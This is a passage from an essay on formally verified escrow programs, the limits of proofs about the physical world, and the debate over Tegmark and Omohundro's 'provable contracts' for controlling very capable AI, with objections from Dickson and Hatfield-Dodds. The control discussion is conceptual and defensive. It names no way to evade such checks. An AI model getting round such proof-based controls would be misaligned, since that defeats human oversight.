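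The theorem assumes a source of truthful declarations, and Ondras gives an example of a source that violates this assumption. *Axiom-Audited Trustworthy Formalization of Game-Theoretic Commitment in Lean* identifies the same assumption, that an outside attestation faithfully reflects intent, as the only trust assumption in the development. Lean can check that the theorem follows from this assumption, but not that a particular enclave satisfies it.

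### Which acts a program can control

Even with a trustworthy escrow, C has to be something the program can do by itself, such as releasing a deposited payment. When the gate outputs C, the money moves, and the network cannot take it back later.

Company B's side of the deal is already harder. Its gate provably releases whatever B deposited, but that might be a string of random characters. The escrow service can test whether the string decrypts the dataset, and the definition of C can include this test. But no property of the gate can establish whether the data are accurate, because that depends on facts about the world.

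A program has much less control over whether a state keeps a treaty for ten years. Suppose two states agree not to build a certain weapon. A program can print "C" on the day they sign, but compliance depends on what happens afterwards in factories the program does not run.

The states could each deposit money that a program pays to the other side after a violation. Someone, perhaps a panel of inspectors, would have to report the violation. One can prove that the program pays if the panel reports a violation, but the proof doesn't cover whether the panel is honest or finds hidden factories. The deposit may still discourage cheating through ordinary incentives, as it would without the proof.

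Some long agreements can be split into acts that a program controls. A ten-year subscription to digital data could be split into 120 monthly exchanges, each with its own deposits and gates, so that neither side has to rely on a promise about the following year. This works for digital goods and money, but a ban on a weapon has no monthly instalment that a program could withhold.

### Proofs about the world and proofs about a model

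Tegmark and Omohundro want to use verified programs far more widely. They propose "provable contracts", in which secure hardware checks that an action complies with a formal specification before allowing it. In one of their examples, a terrorist group tries to use AI to design and release a virus. The design software would only produce things that are provably safe for humans, the DNA synthesis machine would not run without a proof of safety, and the drones would not fly without one. Higher-level contracts would control who may change the rules, much as the escrow service locks the gates.

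They argue that this is the only path to guaranteed control of a very capable AI, because a system cannot prove a false theorem or do what is provably impossible, however intelligent it is. Proofs are also easy to check, so people could use proofs from an AI they do not trust. The gates rely on the same two facts.

Andrew Dickson objects that a proof covers a model of the world, not the world itself. A program has exact rules, so a proof about its text can apply directly to what it does. Biology has no complete set of such rules. Even if it did, nobody could measure the initial state of a human body precisely enough to derive a strong guarantee. A DNA synthesiser can provably refuse every sequence on a list, but whether a sequence is safe for humans depends on cells, immune systems and how people behave in an epidemic.

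Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar point in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He estimates that such a proof would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since we do not know what much of the RNA in the human body does. He supports using AI to write verified software, but not as a substitute for other work on AI safety. He also doubts that systems limited to such software could compete with generally capable AI.

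Omohundro replied that he agrees with most of Dickson's specific points but draws different conclusions. He accepts that the limited use of formal methods so far is some evidence of serious obstacles. But he expects AI to create much more dangerous opponents and to become much better at mathematics, so past experience may be a poor guide.

He has been right about the mathematics. In 2023 he and Tegmark wrote that AI did not yet have all the abilities their plan required, and AI agents have since written most of Duclaux and colleagues' formalisation. This progress makes proofs easier to produce, but it does not resolve Dickson's objection, which would apply equally if proofs took no effort. Better science and measurements could make the models more accurate, and AI may speed up both, but experiments have to establish that accuracy.

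The escrow avoids most of this dispute because its specification concerns a digital ledger. The rule "500 euros move from this account to that one" has an exact meaning in the ledger's software, and engineers can compare the model with the code line by line. The remaining physical assumptions are that the machines work as designed and that nobody tampers with them. Chip designers already deal with such assumptions by proving properties of small components and testing the whole design with random inputs.
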